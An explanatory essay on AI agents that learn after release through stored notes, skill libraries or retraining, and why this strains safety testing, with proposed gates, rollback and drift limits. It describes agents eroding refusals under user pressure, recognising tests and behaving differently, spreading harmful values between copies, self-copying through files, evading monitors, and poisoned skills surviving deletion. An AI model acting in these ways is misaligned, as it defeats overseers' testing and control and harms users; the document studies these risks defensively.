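According to enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI warns users that a GPT may behave differently once it is moved to a plugin, and advises creators to test the plugin on their usual tasks. Creators must also share the plugin with everyone who used the GPT. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026), an Italian article on the retirement of custom GPTs, adds that the instructions carry over as a skill, but that creators will often have to rebuild custom connections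 to outside services. A baker who had used such a connection to give the GPT a memory might therefore lose the only part of it that learned.

Plugins don't train themselves on their users either. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the creator of a shared workspace plugin, or an administrator with the right permissions, updates it by describing the change to Plugin Creator and then testing the result. OpenAI sets out no separate memory rule for plugins. ChatGPT's ordinary memory belongs to the user's account and, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, can draw on past chats, files and connected apps. Since a plugin works inside an ordinary conversation, a fan's nut allergy could probably carry over from one chat to the next, but only in that fan's account. The plugin would still suggest the almond flour to other fans.

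For organisations, OpenAI also offers workspace agents, which have their own memory. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as "an evolution of GPTs" that "get better as teams use them", because people can correct them in conversation and they remember what they have learned. The announcement includes customers' praise but no measurement of the improvement. By default, a workspace agent asks permission before making changes in a connected app, such as sending an email or editing a document. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says builders can change this setting to "Never ask" for some apps. Builders can also republish an earlier version of the agent.

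### How an agent learns through text

An agent can learn without any change to its weights if a program saves lessons and puts the relevant ones in the model's input. With $M_t$ for the stored lessons at time $t$ and $R$ for the rule that selects some of them, the reply becomes

$$y \sim \pi_{\Theta}(\cdot \mid x, R(M_t, x))$$

The model's weights $\Theta$ have no time subscript because they don't change. Only $M_t$ does.

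Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a demonstration by a data-storage company, shows the process on a small scale. The company built an agent that answers questions about a made-up retailer's sales, and deliberately didn't tell it three of the business's rules. One of them was that orders marked "INTERNAL" are only tests. A user asked how many orders the retailer had in 2025, and the agent answered 11,450. The right number was 10,891, because 559 of the orders were tests. The correction took five steps:

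1. The user clicked thumbs-down and wrote that the count looked too high. The system linked this comment to its log of the question, the database query and the result.
2. A language model read the comment and the log and drafted a diagnosis. It suspected test orders but wasn't sure, so it asked whether the count should leave out certain channels.
3. A person who knew the business answered the question and approved a lesson: rows marked "INTERNAL" are test orders, and the agent should exclude them from every figure.
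4. The system stored the lesson in a searchable table.
5. When another user asked about orders from January to June 2026, the agent retrieved the lesson and gave the correct answer, 5,451. Without it, the agent answered 5,734.

Snowflake then put 33 new questions to the agent, with and without the three approved lessons. It answered 16 correctly without them and all 33 with them. The test was about as favourable as one could design, because the agent's errors came from three missing rules and the lessons supplied them. Most of an audience's complaints don't have an answer that somebody can look up. Still, the demonstration shows that three sentences can greatly improve an agent's accuracy, and that a person is most useful when the cause of an error is unclear. The user's comment was too vague to act on, and without the business expert's answer, the agent would have had to rely on the language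 model's guess about the cause.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop with no person in it. The agent starts with an empty memory and carries out tasks on websites or fixes faults in software. After each task, a language model reads the record of what the agent did and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system then draws strategies worth repeating from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice, and is simply added to the memory.

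Before the next task, the system looks for lessons from similar tasks. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between a task's list $q$ and a stored list $m$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert}$$

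Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If $q$ is (3, 4), a lesson at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, while a lesson at (4, −3) scores 0. The system adds the best-matching lessons to the model's instructions. It can miss a relevant lesson whose wording places it too far from the task, so a warning about almond flour in cakes might not come up when a fan asks about a pie crust.

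On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, the memory raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On a test of real software repair, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 percentage points. When the agent attempted each WebArena task five times and drew lessons by comparing the attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 51.8%. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may gain less.

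Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% on the shopping tasks with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures added. A rival method, which stores reusable routines and has no way to turn a failed attempt into a warning, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when Ouyang and colleagues gave it failures too.

The system also worked with a fairly inaccurate judge. On the shopping tasks, the judging model was right about success or failure only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality by flipping correct labels at random, and found similar results for any judge that was right 70–90% of the time. This is encouraging for agents that have to assess themselves, but random errors are the easiest kind to tolerate because they don't all favor the same wrong answer. If four hundred people like a "nut-free" cake made with almond flour, the error is the same every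 time, and the agent will store the cake as a success.

### Skill files and MetaClaw

Open-source agents make this kind of learning easy to install. OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Wang and colleagues retrained, can connect to more than 20 messaging channels. MetaClaw, the system by Xia and colleagues that writes new rules after failures, sits between an assistant like this and the company that supplies its model. It keeps the rules in a library and adds the relevant ones to the assistant's instructions, so the assistant in effect edits them itself. The rules are in ordinary language, so the owner can read them, unlike a change to the weights.

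The way the library grows is less reassuring. With $S_g$ for the library after $g$ rounds of additions, $D_g$ for the failures since the last round and $E$ for the model that writes the rules, each round is

$$S_{g+1} = S_g \cup E(S_g, D_g)$$

The symbol $\cup$ means the new library contains everything in the old one plus the additions. The formula has no term for removing a rule, and ReasoningBank's basic version also only adds. If the model misdiagnoses a complaint and writes "never mention allergens", the rule stays in the library until somebody notices and removes it.

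MetaClaw also retrains the model's weights, so it allows a direct comparison between written rules alone and rules plus retraining. Xia and colleagues wrote a test of 934 questions spread over 44 simulated working days. Some were multiple-choice questions about procedures. Others required the agent to edit or create files, and the agent completed these tasks only if its output passed every check run by a program. The first part covered 30 days of increasingly difficult work, and each question came with the result of the previous one. The second part covered 14 days and concentrated on tasks that depend on house rules, such as how to write a date.

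The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker Kimi-K2.5. They retrained only Kimi, over five days. In the table, "accuracy" is the average score per question and "completed" is the share of file tasks that passed every check.

| Model and method | Part 1 accuracy | Part 1 completed | Part 2 accuracy | Part 2 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, unchanged | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
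| GPT-5.2, written rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, unchanged | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, written rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules and retraining | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Rules alone accounted for about a third of Kimi's total gain in accuracy in each part, and retraining added the rest. The gap between the two effects was widest for the file tasks in the first part, where Kimi completed 2.0% with or without rules and 16.5% after retraining. In the second part, where the work mostly involved following house rules, writing them down raised completion by 15.6 percentage points, nearly as much as the 18.1 points that retraining then added.

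Two of the researchers' examples show why. On day 2, the system recorded a rule that the agent should always back up a file before changing it. On day 19, GPT-5.2 without the rule overwrote a project file and scored zero, while GPT-5.2 with the rule made the backup and got full marks. In the other example, Kimi could understand a written instruction but needed training to complete the whole task correctly. It had to add a record with four fields to a log, and although a written rule told it how to format the time, it left out one of the fields. After retraining, it included all four.

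Retraining made Kimi better at handling files but slightly less accurate on multiple-choice questions. This is a mild form of the trade-off between new and old skills that makes continual retraining difficult. MetaClaw discards older training examples whenever it writes new rules. Otherwise, according to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*, retraining would penalize the model for mistakes that a rule had already fixed.

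The improvement didn't last all 30 days. Kimi with rules and retraining reached almost 80% accuracy around days 19 and 20, but between days 23 and 30 all five versions fell to similarly low scores. Xia and colleagues attribute the decline to harder tasks. That is plausible, since they designed the difficulty to increase and the unchanged models declined too. But it doesn't rule out some harm from the accumulating rules, because the hardest questions always came when the rule library was oldest. Running the same days in a different order would help separate the two explanations.

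The comparison is also missing a version of Kimi retrained without any written rules, so the researchers can't say how much of the final gain needed the rules. They warn that they wrote the tasks themselves, so the size of the gains may not carry over to real users. Even after adaptation, Kimi was less accurate in both parts than GPT-5.2 with no adaptation, though it completed slightly more of the first part's file tasks. A creator in that position might have done about as well by switching to a stronger model without any retraining.

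In a separate test, Xia and colleagues added written rules to an automated research system that takes an idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper. Without any retraining, the share of stages it had to retry fell from 10.5% to 7.9%, and the average number of revision rounds fell from 2.0 to 1.2. Many of the mistakes in such a system recur, such as badly formatted citations, so written reminders work well against them.

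### "Self-learning" content systems

The systems that marketers offer to creators mostly work at the level of text too, and some learn less than their names suggest. *A self-learning AI content system built with Claude*, from twogirlsoneclaude, a newsletter by two marketers, describes one that Will Leatherman built for the agency Catalyst Content. Every Monday at 8 a.m., the system collects industry news, posts by other LinkedIn creators, YouTube videos and Leatherman's own recent posts that did well. It scores ideas on whether they have a fresh topic, supporting evidence, appeal to a particular kind of customer and a strong opinion. In the week described, the system found 12 ideas and kept five. Claude then wrote a post for each, with two alternative opening lines, and chose the line with more tension.

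The system learns in one step. When it scores new ideas, it considers which posts did well in the past two weeks. Claude's weights don't change, and the written description of the brand and the skill that tells Claude how to write change only when Leatherman edits them. Because older results no longer count, this step doesn't build up knowledge of the audience over time. The freshness test also works against this learning, since the system should now avoid a topic that did well last week.

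According to the newsletter, the output gets better "the longer you run it and the more feedback you give". The newsletter reports no test of this, such as comparing new posts with posts from a copy of the system that ignored past results. The system runs "without any manual input" but doesn't publish by itself. It saves the posts as drafts in a scheduling tool and sends a message that they are ready for review. Leatherman can pick the other opening line, rewrite a post or throw it away.

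Each message gets less review when agents reply to fans. In Digiday's *Creators turn to agentic AI to manage fan engagement*, three creators describe giving their own writing and comments to tools such as Soopra, which then answer followers in the creator's voice. One of them, the writer and film producer Marcella Cortland, keeps a daily journal for the agent: "these are my thoughts today, and that educates my persona". The agent learns about Cortland as the material she supplies changes, and the article gives no sign that it learns from the fans.

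The creators control these agents mainly by deciding when to use them. Paige Piskin turns hers on and off depending on how many messages are coming in, and none of the three uses an agent under sponsored posts. This limits the damage a bad reply can do to a business relationship, but it doesn't detect bad replies. The AI analyst Allison Harbin told Digiday that after a few turns of conversation, a chatbot's answers drift increasingly far from the original topic. This drift can happen without the model learning anything, because the growing conversation is part of its input.

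### Whether text changes behaviour less than retraining does

"Self-training" is a misleading name for these products because their models stay fixed, but a few sentences of input can still change an agent's behaviour substantially. Three lessons doubled the accuracy of Snowflake's agent. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, stored notes worked about as quickly as retraining for a single simulated user.

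Stored text can also become more sophisticated with experience. Ouyang and colleagues tracked the lessons their agent wrote about finding a particular user's information on a website. The agent began with simple instructions to look for the right link. It later wrote instructions to check that it had the right identifier, then ones to use search and filters so as not to miss anything, and finally ones to compare what it had found with what the task required. The researchers liken this to the way a model's behaviour develops during reinforcement learning. This is a single example that they chose, but none of these changes required updating the model's weights.

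MetaClaw's results suggest that written rules may not help with work that needs many correct steps in a row. Kimi completed no more of the first part's file tasks with rules than without them. A written lesson also has no effect unless the system retrieves it, whereas retrained weights are used for every reply. This dependence on retrieval also makes text easier to control. If the owner deletes a bad note, the agent will go back to its earlier behaviour as long as nothing else has changed.

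These experiments measure whether an agent got better at its task, but none measures how far each method moves it from the version that somebody tested. An agent can score the same as before while behaving quite differently. A suitable experiment would give four identical copies of an agent the same months of audience interaction. One copy would stay unchanged, one would only write notes, one would only retrain and one would do both. The vendor would have to leave the underlying model in place throughout, since changes caused by replacing it could be mistaken for learning.

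The experimenters would then put the same $n$ prompts to every copy many times. The prompts would include old tasks, new tasks and requests that the agent ought to refuse. For each prompt $q_i$, they would compare the range of answers the tested version gave, $P_0$, with the range a copy gives now, $P_t$:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(P_0(\cdot \mid q_i),\, P_t(\cdot \mid q_i)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between the two. If the tested version left the allergy warning off 10% of its recipes and a copy now leaves it off 40%, $d$ for that prompt could be 0.3. The unchanged copy would show how much of $D_t$ is due to chance. If $D_t$ were about as large for the copy that only wrote notes as for the retrained one, the owner would have as much reason to test a new note before using it as Cursor has to test a new checkpoint.

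## The view that learning after release defeats safety testing

Cursor runs its test suites on every new checkpoint before users get it. Some safety researchers doubt that testing can keep up with an agent that never stops learning. They argue that a safety test result applies to the version tested, but a self-updating agent changes as people use it, so after enough use the result no longer applies to the agent they are running.

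The 2025 keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warned that many methods of testing models, and of training them to behave as intended, assume a single model that stays the same.

### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), by Fazl Barez, sets out the argument in detail. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. A government institute that checks the model for dangerous abilities is therefore testing the same model that users will get, and its report stays valid until the next version. If the model keeps learning from its users, it keeps changing after the institute's test, so users get a series of versions that the institute has not tested.

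Barez's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. Six months later, all of these results could be out of date.

CodeBot's abilities could drift. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them, although nobody planned this.

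CodeBot could also learn to refuse less often. When it refuses a request, some users object that they need the code for security testing, and many of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction will usually be rewarded for giving in, even when the user is a criminal who wants working malware. The baking agent could similarly learn to leave out its allergy warnings, because each complaint about them would push it that way, and most fans who complain probably have no allergy. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe.

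Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise tests by their formal wording or systematic probing, and behave more cautiously during them. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the company's model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in the fake one. Cassano was talking about simulated training environments, but a model with this ability could also behave differently in a safety test.

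Cursor can release a checkpoint every five hours. If outside auditors took two weeks to examine one of them, the number of versions released in the meantime could reach

$$\frac{14 \times 24}{5} \approx 67$$

and the auditors' report would describe a model from a fortnight earlier.

The report would still be useful, because neighbouring checkpoints usually differ only slightly and a test of one is good evidence about the next. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes evidence as decaying at different rates for different systems, until it is too weak to support the decision based on it. On this view, how long a test result remains useful depends on how quickly the particular agent changes in ways that matter for safety. CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it provides no evidence about how quickly that happens.

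Barez applies the argument only to weights, because somebody can delete a harmful document that an agent retrieves. Others also apply it to agents whose models are fixed. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a test score can look stable while the agent's memory fills with outdated assumptions and its tools start to work differently. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that memory settings can change what a fixed model does from one session to the next. The wider version matters more to creators, since most of their agents learn through text rather than changes to their weights.

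A list of releases doesn't show when to test again. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployed agent whose performance changed at times when no new release was on record. The change was also hard to measure, because the mix of people scoring the agent hid a real improvement until the scores were adjusted for who the reviewers were.

### How an agent's values might change

CodeBot's refusals erode because of a poor reward. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Subramani et al., 2026) describes three ways a deeper change could happen, in which an agent comes to pursue different goals from those its developers gave it.

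The agent might generalise in ways that the developer can't control. Before release, the developer chooses training tasks carefully and can remove any that reward bad behaviour, but after release the tasks come from whatever job the agent has. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people whose work changes them, such as salespeople who get better at manipulation. Wang and colleagues trained an assistant to help a simulated student avoid obvious signs of AI writing in homework, and Subramani and colleagues say this is arguably an example of a job with poor incentives.

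Training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. They also cite emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Both cases come from deliberate training by developers, so they show that such side effects occur but not how common they would be in an agent learning from its users.

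An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Suppose the baking agent has instructions to please fans and to protect their health, and these goals keep conflicting over allergy warnings. It might decide that one goal always comes first. Subramani and colleagues expect this kind of reflection when goals conflict, when a situation is so unfamiliar that human wishes are unclear, or when developers encourage it. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, for example, express the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection. An agent with memory can carry its conclusions into later conversations.

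The result might be an improvement, such as concern for animals as well as people, or it might be terrible. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about whether agents will reflect on their goals. An agent could think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile.

Finally, values could spread between copies of an agent. Several copies of a coding agent can already share one file of notes, and later agents may share a large memory or even updates to their weights. Subramani and colleagues take up an argument by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Most values give a copy no particular reason to influence other copies, but a copy that wants long-term influence has one, so its values are more likely than others to end up in the shared memory. A rare fault could become common this way, even if testers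 never saw it.

Uncontrolled generalisation has the most evidence of the three. The argument about reflection is largely a prediction. Spread through shared memory requires several copies that learn from one another, so it might affect a vendor whose thousands of agents share their lessons, but not a creator with a single agent.

### Loss of the last-mover advantage

Developers normally do safety training near the end of a model's development, so they can correct what it learned earlier, test the result and freeze the weights. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage. Developers lose this advantage when an agent learns after release, because its latest training comes from users. Barez adds that the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests are not separate from those that give it its skills. Retraining, which can make a model forget old tasks, could therefore also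 make it forget its safety training.

Testing before release also becomes less informative because the model hasn't yet accumulated months of experience, even if automated tools put it through thousands of situations. Testers could invent a memory of the right size, but it would be much harder to invent one in which each entry follows from earlier events, as happens when an agent posts a recipe, reads the complaints, changes its approach and gets new complaints. Testers could also examine the agent at regular intervals after release, but this would cost more.

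Learning after release also removes some of the benefit of filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A current model can read such material after release, but can combine only a limited amount within one conversation. An agent that keeps learning could absorb all of it over time. A company could filter what the agent learns from, but an attacker could supply harmful examples one at a time, and these are harder to spot than a complete data set submitted for training.

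### Why unlimited, unreadable updates are worse

Subramani and colleagues consider all these risks much more severe when updates are unbounded and unreadable. Unbounded updates can make an agent differ by any amount from the checkpoint the testers examined, and people can't tell what an agent has learned by inspecting unreadable updates, which include most weight changes.

Suppose the baking agent has concluded that allergy warnings annoy people and should be left out. If it keeps its lessons in a text file of at most 50 lines, the owner can find and delete that line, or empty the file to restore the agent that was tested. A filter could also catch the lesson before the agent saves it. If the lesson is instead spread over millions of weights, the owner will notice only that warnings are missing, perhaps months after they began to disappear.

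Being able to read each update doesn't limit how much an agent can change. MetaClaw's rules are readable, but its library of rules only grows, and few owners would read the thousandth rule as carefully as the tenth. Limiting each update, as OpenClaw-RL does, doesn't limit the total change either, because many small steps in the same direction can add up.

Text has the disadvantage of being easy to copy. An agent whose personality and lessons are all in a few files could reproduce itself by copying them, without stealing any weights. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about unreadable memory shared between many copies. They think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, but they expect open-source versions to appear. If those were far more capable, the companies might feel pressure to follow.

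### The case for gates and rollback

People who run agents commercially have a practical answer, which is to test every change before it goes live. *Continual learning for AI agents and LLM systems*, a guide from Arize, which sells software for testing and monitoring agents, treats learning as a series of small releases. The team finds a recurring failure, changes the smallest part of the agent that could have caused it, and runs the old and new versions on the same test cases. Some of these cases are unrelated to the failure, to check whether the change broke something else. If the new version passes, the team releases it under a named owner, keeps the old version ready, and monitors how the new one performs with real users.

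Arize writes, "Autonomy should follow reversibility and risk." Under this rule, a small change to how the agent ranks search results can go live automatically after passing its tests, while a broad rewrite of its instructions needs a person's approval. Changes to permissions, spending limits and safety rules need explicit human approval and a security review. Arize treats new weights as a full model release because their effects are slower to trace and reverse. The baking agent could therefore learn by itself which cakes fans like, but its owner would have to approve any change to the allergy warnings.

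This answers much of the argument. Barez imagines an agent that changes with every interaction, whereas Cursor's model changes in steps and has to pass tests at each one. Learning can also make an agent safer. Subramani and colleagues point out that monitors can also inspect an agent's memories if they are readable, and that developers could quickly retrain an agent that misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation.

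Gates also have some experimental support. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which attackers contributed three of the 30 records that an agent learned from, hoping it would turn them into a harmful skill. Without a gate, all 25 harmful skills counted in the test got through. A gate that required support from more than one independent group of sources blocked all 25. However, the researchers assumed that the system already knew which records belonged together, and coordinated attackers could pretend to be independent. If the agent learns from a public account, one person with several accounts might be able to get past the gate.

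### What a fixed test suite misses

A gate can catch only what its tests measure. Arize's guide gives the example of a customer-service agent that mustn't guess an order's status. An automatic check passes a reply if it asks for the order number and doesn't contain "has shipped", "was delivered" or "is in transit". The reply "Your parcel left our warehouse yesterday. What is your order number?" would pass, even if the agent had made up the status. The example is only a tutorial, and Arize recommends adding more cases and reading individual failures. But a learning agent can change its wording at any time, and a fixed check won't adapt to the new wording.

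Repeated use also weakens a test. Even if the agent never sees the questions, it gets some information about them each time an update passes or fails. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) says that a hidden test used for one proposal after another needs a separate argument for why its results are still valid. Luck is a problem too. If a gate wrongly passes one harmful update in 20, and 67 harmful updates come up independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

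$$1 - 0.95^{67} \approx 97\%$$

Another weakness comes from comparing each version only with the one before, because small declines can add up. Suppose the tested agent refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the gate tolerates a drop of half a percentage point per update because small differences are often noise. Then 67 updates in a row could each pass while the refusal rate fell to 65.5%.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, designs a gate to deal with these problems. The agent can propose any update it likes, but it has no control over the test. Once the proposed version is fixed, the system draws fresh test cases and applies two rules. With $Q$ for the average score on a scale from 0 to 1, the new version must do noticeably better than the current one on at least one goal:

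$$Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{current}} \geq \delta$$

On every protected ability, it must also stay close to a fixed reference version:

$$Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{reference}} \geq -\epsilon$$

The people in charge choose $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ before they see any results. Because the reference stays the same, the refusal rate in the example couldn't keep falling by half a point at a time. If the owner later adopts a new reference, the system compares it with the old one and tracks the total loss allowed so far. Lonkar also divides the permitted risk of error among all the updates in the sequence, so that making many attempts doesn't make a pass by chance likely.

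An update must also meet certain requirements regardless of its score, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. It then goes through a limited trial release before becoming permanent.

The cost of fresh test cases is considerable. Lonkar's calculation uses a standard statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality. For one ability and a 5% risk of error, the margin of uncertainty with $n$ cases is

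$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 20}{n}}$$

which comes to 0.05 when $n$ is about 2,400. If the new version scores the same as the reference on 2,400 cases, the owner can rule out a loss of more than five points. At one release every five hours, that would take about 11,500 new cases a day for a single ability. Other statistical methods may need fewer. But Lonkar's gate also needs extra cases for each update to check the automatic judge against a more trusted one, since an update might change the agent's style in a way that the judge happens to like.

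Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, but hasn't tried the gate on a real agent. The gate's guarantees also apply only to the kinds of cases the tests sample. If fans start asking the baking agent about medicines, testing it on recipes won't show how it answers those questions.

### Whether a bad update can be undone

Rollback is supposed to limit the damage when a gate fails. Restoring an old checkpoint or text file is easy if somebody has kept it. But as Lonkar notes, rollback restores the agent's configuration and can't undo what the agent has already done. Correcting the agent doesn't help a fan who has already baked the "nut-free" cake with almond flour.

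Rollback can also undo useful learning when a fault takes time to appear. If Cursor found that a checkpoint from ten days earlier had introduced a problem, it might have released 48 versions since. Going back would remove the problem, along with everything useful the model had learned in those ten days.

Deleting only the bad lesson would avoid this loss, but the agent may have already used that lesson in other things it wrote. Suppose a fan persuades the baking agent that almond flour contains no nuts. The agent saves this as a note and later writes a skill for nut-free baking that relies on it. If the owner deletes the note, the skill remains. Chen and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack that exploits this. After researchers deleted the poisoned records, 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded. This weakens Barez's contrast between weights and text, because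 deleting a document may not remove what the agent learned from it.

Chen and colleagues found much research on keeping bad updates out and stopping harmful actions, but little evidence about full repair. Few studies check whether a repair reached everything derived from the bad update, or whether the fault returns once the agent starts learning again. Attacks are easier to demonstrate than repairs because one success proves that an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place from which the fault could return.

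SafeEvolve, one defence in the survey, tracks which skills lead to unsafe results and retires them. In its developers' tests, the agent never retrieved a retired skill again, but they didn't show that retiring a skill also removed everything the agent had derived from it. Chen and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims to have repaired an agent to list which copies they found, which they tested and which they couldn't reach.

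### Proposed remedies and what has been tried

Barez proposes limiting drift, logging updates, separating stable parts from changeable ones, and certifying agents continuously, but says none of these methods is fully developed. Developers have tried parts of each, mostly to make agents more useful or reliable.

A limit on drift would trigger new tests, or stop the learning, when an agent had moved too far from its tested version. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the distance with a fixed set of safety questions, much like the comparison of four identical agents described earlier. They point out that this measures how much an agent has changed, and that somebody still has to check whether it has become safer or more dangerous. Nobody has established how much drift is acceptable.

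Pacchiardi and colleagues want to predict drift because an agent that learns separately from each user changes too often for anyone to test every update. They propose giving copies of an agent long simulated histories with different users and pausing the learning at intervals to test them. They would use the results to train a second program to forecast how a real agent will drift. Pausing matters because, as Barez warns, an agent that learned from its tests might learn to pass them instead of becoming safe. If the forecasts became unreliable, a circuit-breaker would stop the learning or undo some of it.

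So far, researchers have built only small parts of this. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation. They also give two reasons why longer forecasts may fail. A tiny difference at the start might grow until prediction is impossible, as with the weather. An agent might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and a thousand simulations might never reach the dangerous one. Simulations can therefore show that such a pattern exists, since one example is enough, but they can't rule it out.

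Work on update logs is further along, at least for text. Reglos keeps a user's old preferences on record, and Arize recommends saving each version of an agent with its test results and the approver's name. Recording where a lesson came from can also improve safety directly. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which labelling each memory with its source's level of authority cut an agent's unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, with almost no effect on the tasks it was allowed to do. Logs are less helpful for changes to weights, because a list of training conversations doesn't show what the model learned from them.

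Researchers have tested separating stable and changeable parts mainly as a way to reduce forgetting, as in Behrouz and colleagues' "sleep" method. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) found that protecting certain directions in the weights helped on average, but performance on some old tasks fell. It also notes that preserving a model's behaviour doesn't make the model safe, since the behaviour might have been bad to begin with. Barez wants the stable part to hold the safety behaviour, which would require knowing where in the model that behaviour is.

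Barez hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will eventually provide this knowledge. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, a program could check them after every update and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. Current methods describe a model at one moment, and no mature tools exist for tracking its features as it continues to learn.

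Repeated certification would give each test result an expiry date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes such a scheme for banks and similar firms. Each agent's certificate lasts for a set period and lists changes that would cancel it early, such as new access, more consequential actions, the removal of an important safeguard, or a change to the model that could alter the tested behaviour. The paper includes worked examples for a coding agent and an agent that sorts alerts about financial crime. The scheme would be hard to follow for an agent updated as often as Cursor's, so it suits agents that change less often.

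Character training gives a model a stable personality and set of values. Subramani and colleagues suggest continuing it after release, for example by adding a little before each day's redeployment. This would restore part of the last-mover advantage. They compare the idea to Cursor's frequent retraining, but Jackson and colleagues describe no character training in Cursor's process, so Cursor's results aren't evidence that the idea would work.

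### What developers' risk reports say

AI companies' risk reports on new models could explain how a model might change after release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examined how reports from five developers treat the danger that a few copies of a model pick up harmful goals during their work and pass them on to others. Continual learning would make this easier, but copies of a fixed model could also influence one another through shared code, memory files or instructions.

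Only Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview discussed this. In it, Anthropic argues that the model usually lacks the care and strategic skill to get around the company's monitoring. Redwood Research largely agrees, but expects this reassurance to fail soon as models improve. It also criticizes the report for not returning to the subject in its overall conclusions.

Redwood Research found no substantive analysis of loss of control in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1, xAI's on Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's on GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's included more relevant evidence, for example about monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark did assess the overall risk of loss of control but did not mention spread between copies. Several of these companies have since released newer models, and their later reports may cover more.

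Redwood Research asks Anthropic to treat spread between copies as a separate risk, and to assess whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout its use instead of assuming that they do. Redwood Research is mainly concerned with models working inside the companies that made them. A creator who gives one of these models a year of fans' comments to remember would have to test the resulting agent separately.

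## Whether audience reactions are a sound thing to learn from

When an agent learns from an audience, the audience's reactions mostly determine the direction in which it changes. Tests and approvals can stop a bad update, but they don't set that direction. People disagree about whether what an audience rewards is what it wants or needs.

The case for learning from audience reactions is that they are plentiful and come from the people the agent is meant to serve. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn against the practice but acknowledge that user ratings cost a company nothing, let it train continuously without paying people to label data, and help it tailor the product to each user. For a creator with no research budget, views and likes may be the only measurements available.

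The argument against learning from audience reactions is that likes and clicks show approval and attention, not whether a post was true or helped anyone. Most of the four hundred people who liked the recipe for a "nut-free" cake with almond flour probably never baked it.

### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose an account publishes equal numbers of accurate and sensational posts. Accurate posts get a reaction from 4% of the people who see them, and sensational ones from 6%. After each round, the agent adjusts the share of each style in proportion to its engagement. If $s_t$ is the sensational share in round $t$, then

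$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{6}{4}\cdot\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

so the odds of a post being sensational multiply by 1.5 each time. After five rounds they are about 7.6 to 1, which makes 88% of the posts sensational. After ten rounds it is 98%. Nobody chose this. At least 94% of the people who saw any given post didn't react to it, and their opinions had no effect on the outcome.

The example assumes the engagement rates never change. If followers got bored and the rate for sensational posts also fell to 4%, the mix of posts would stop changing, but it wouldn't return to an even split.

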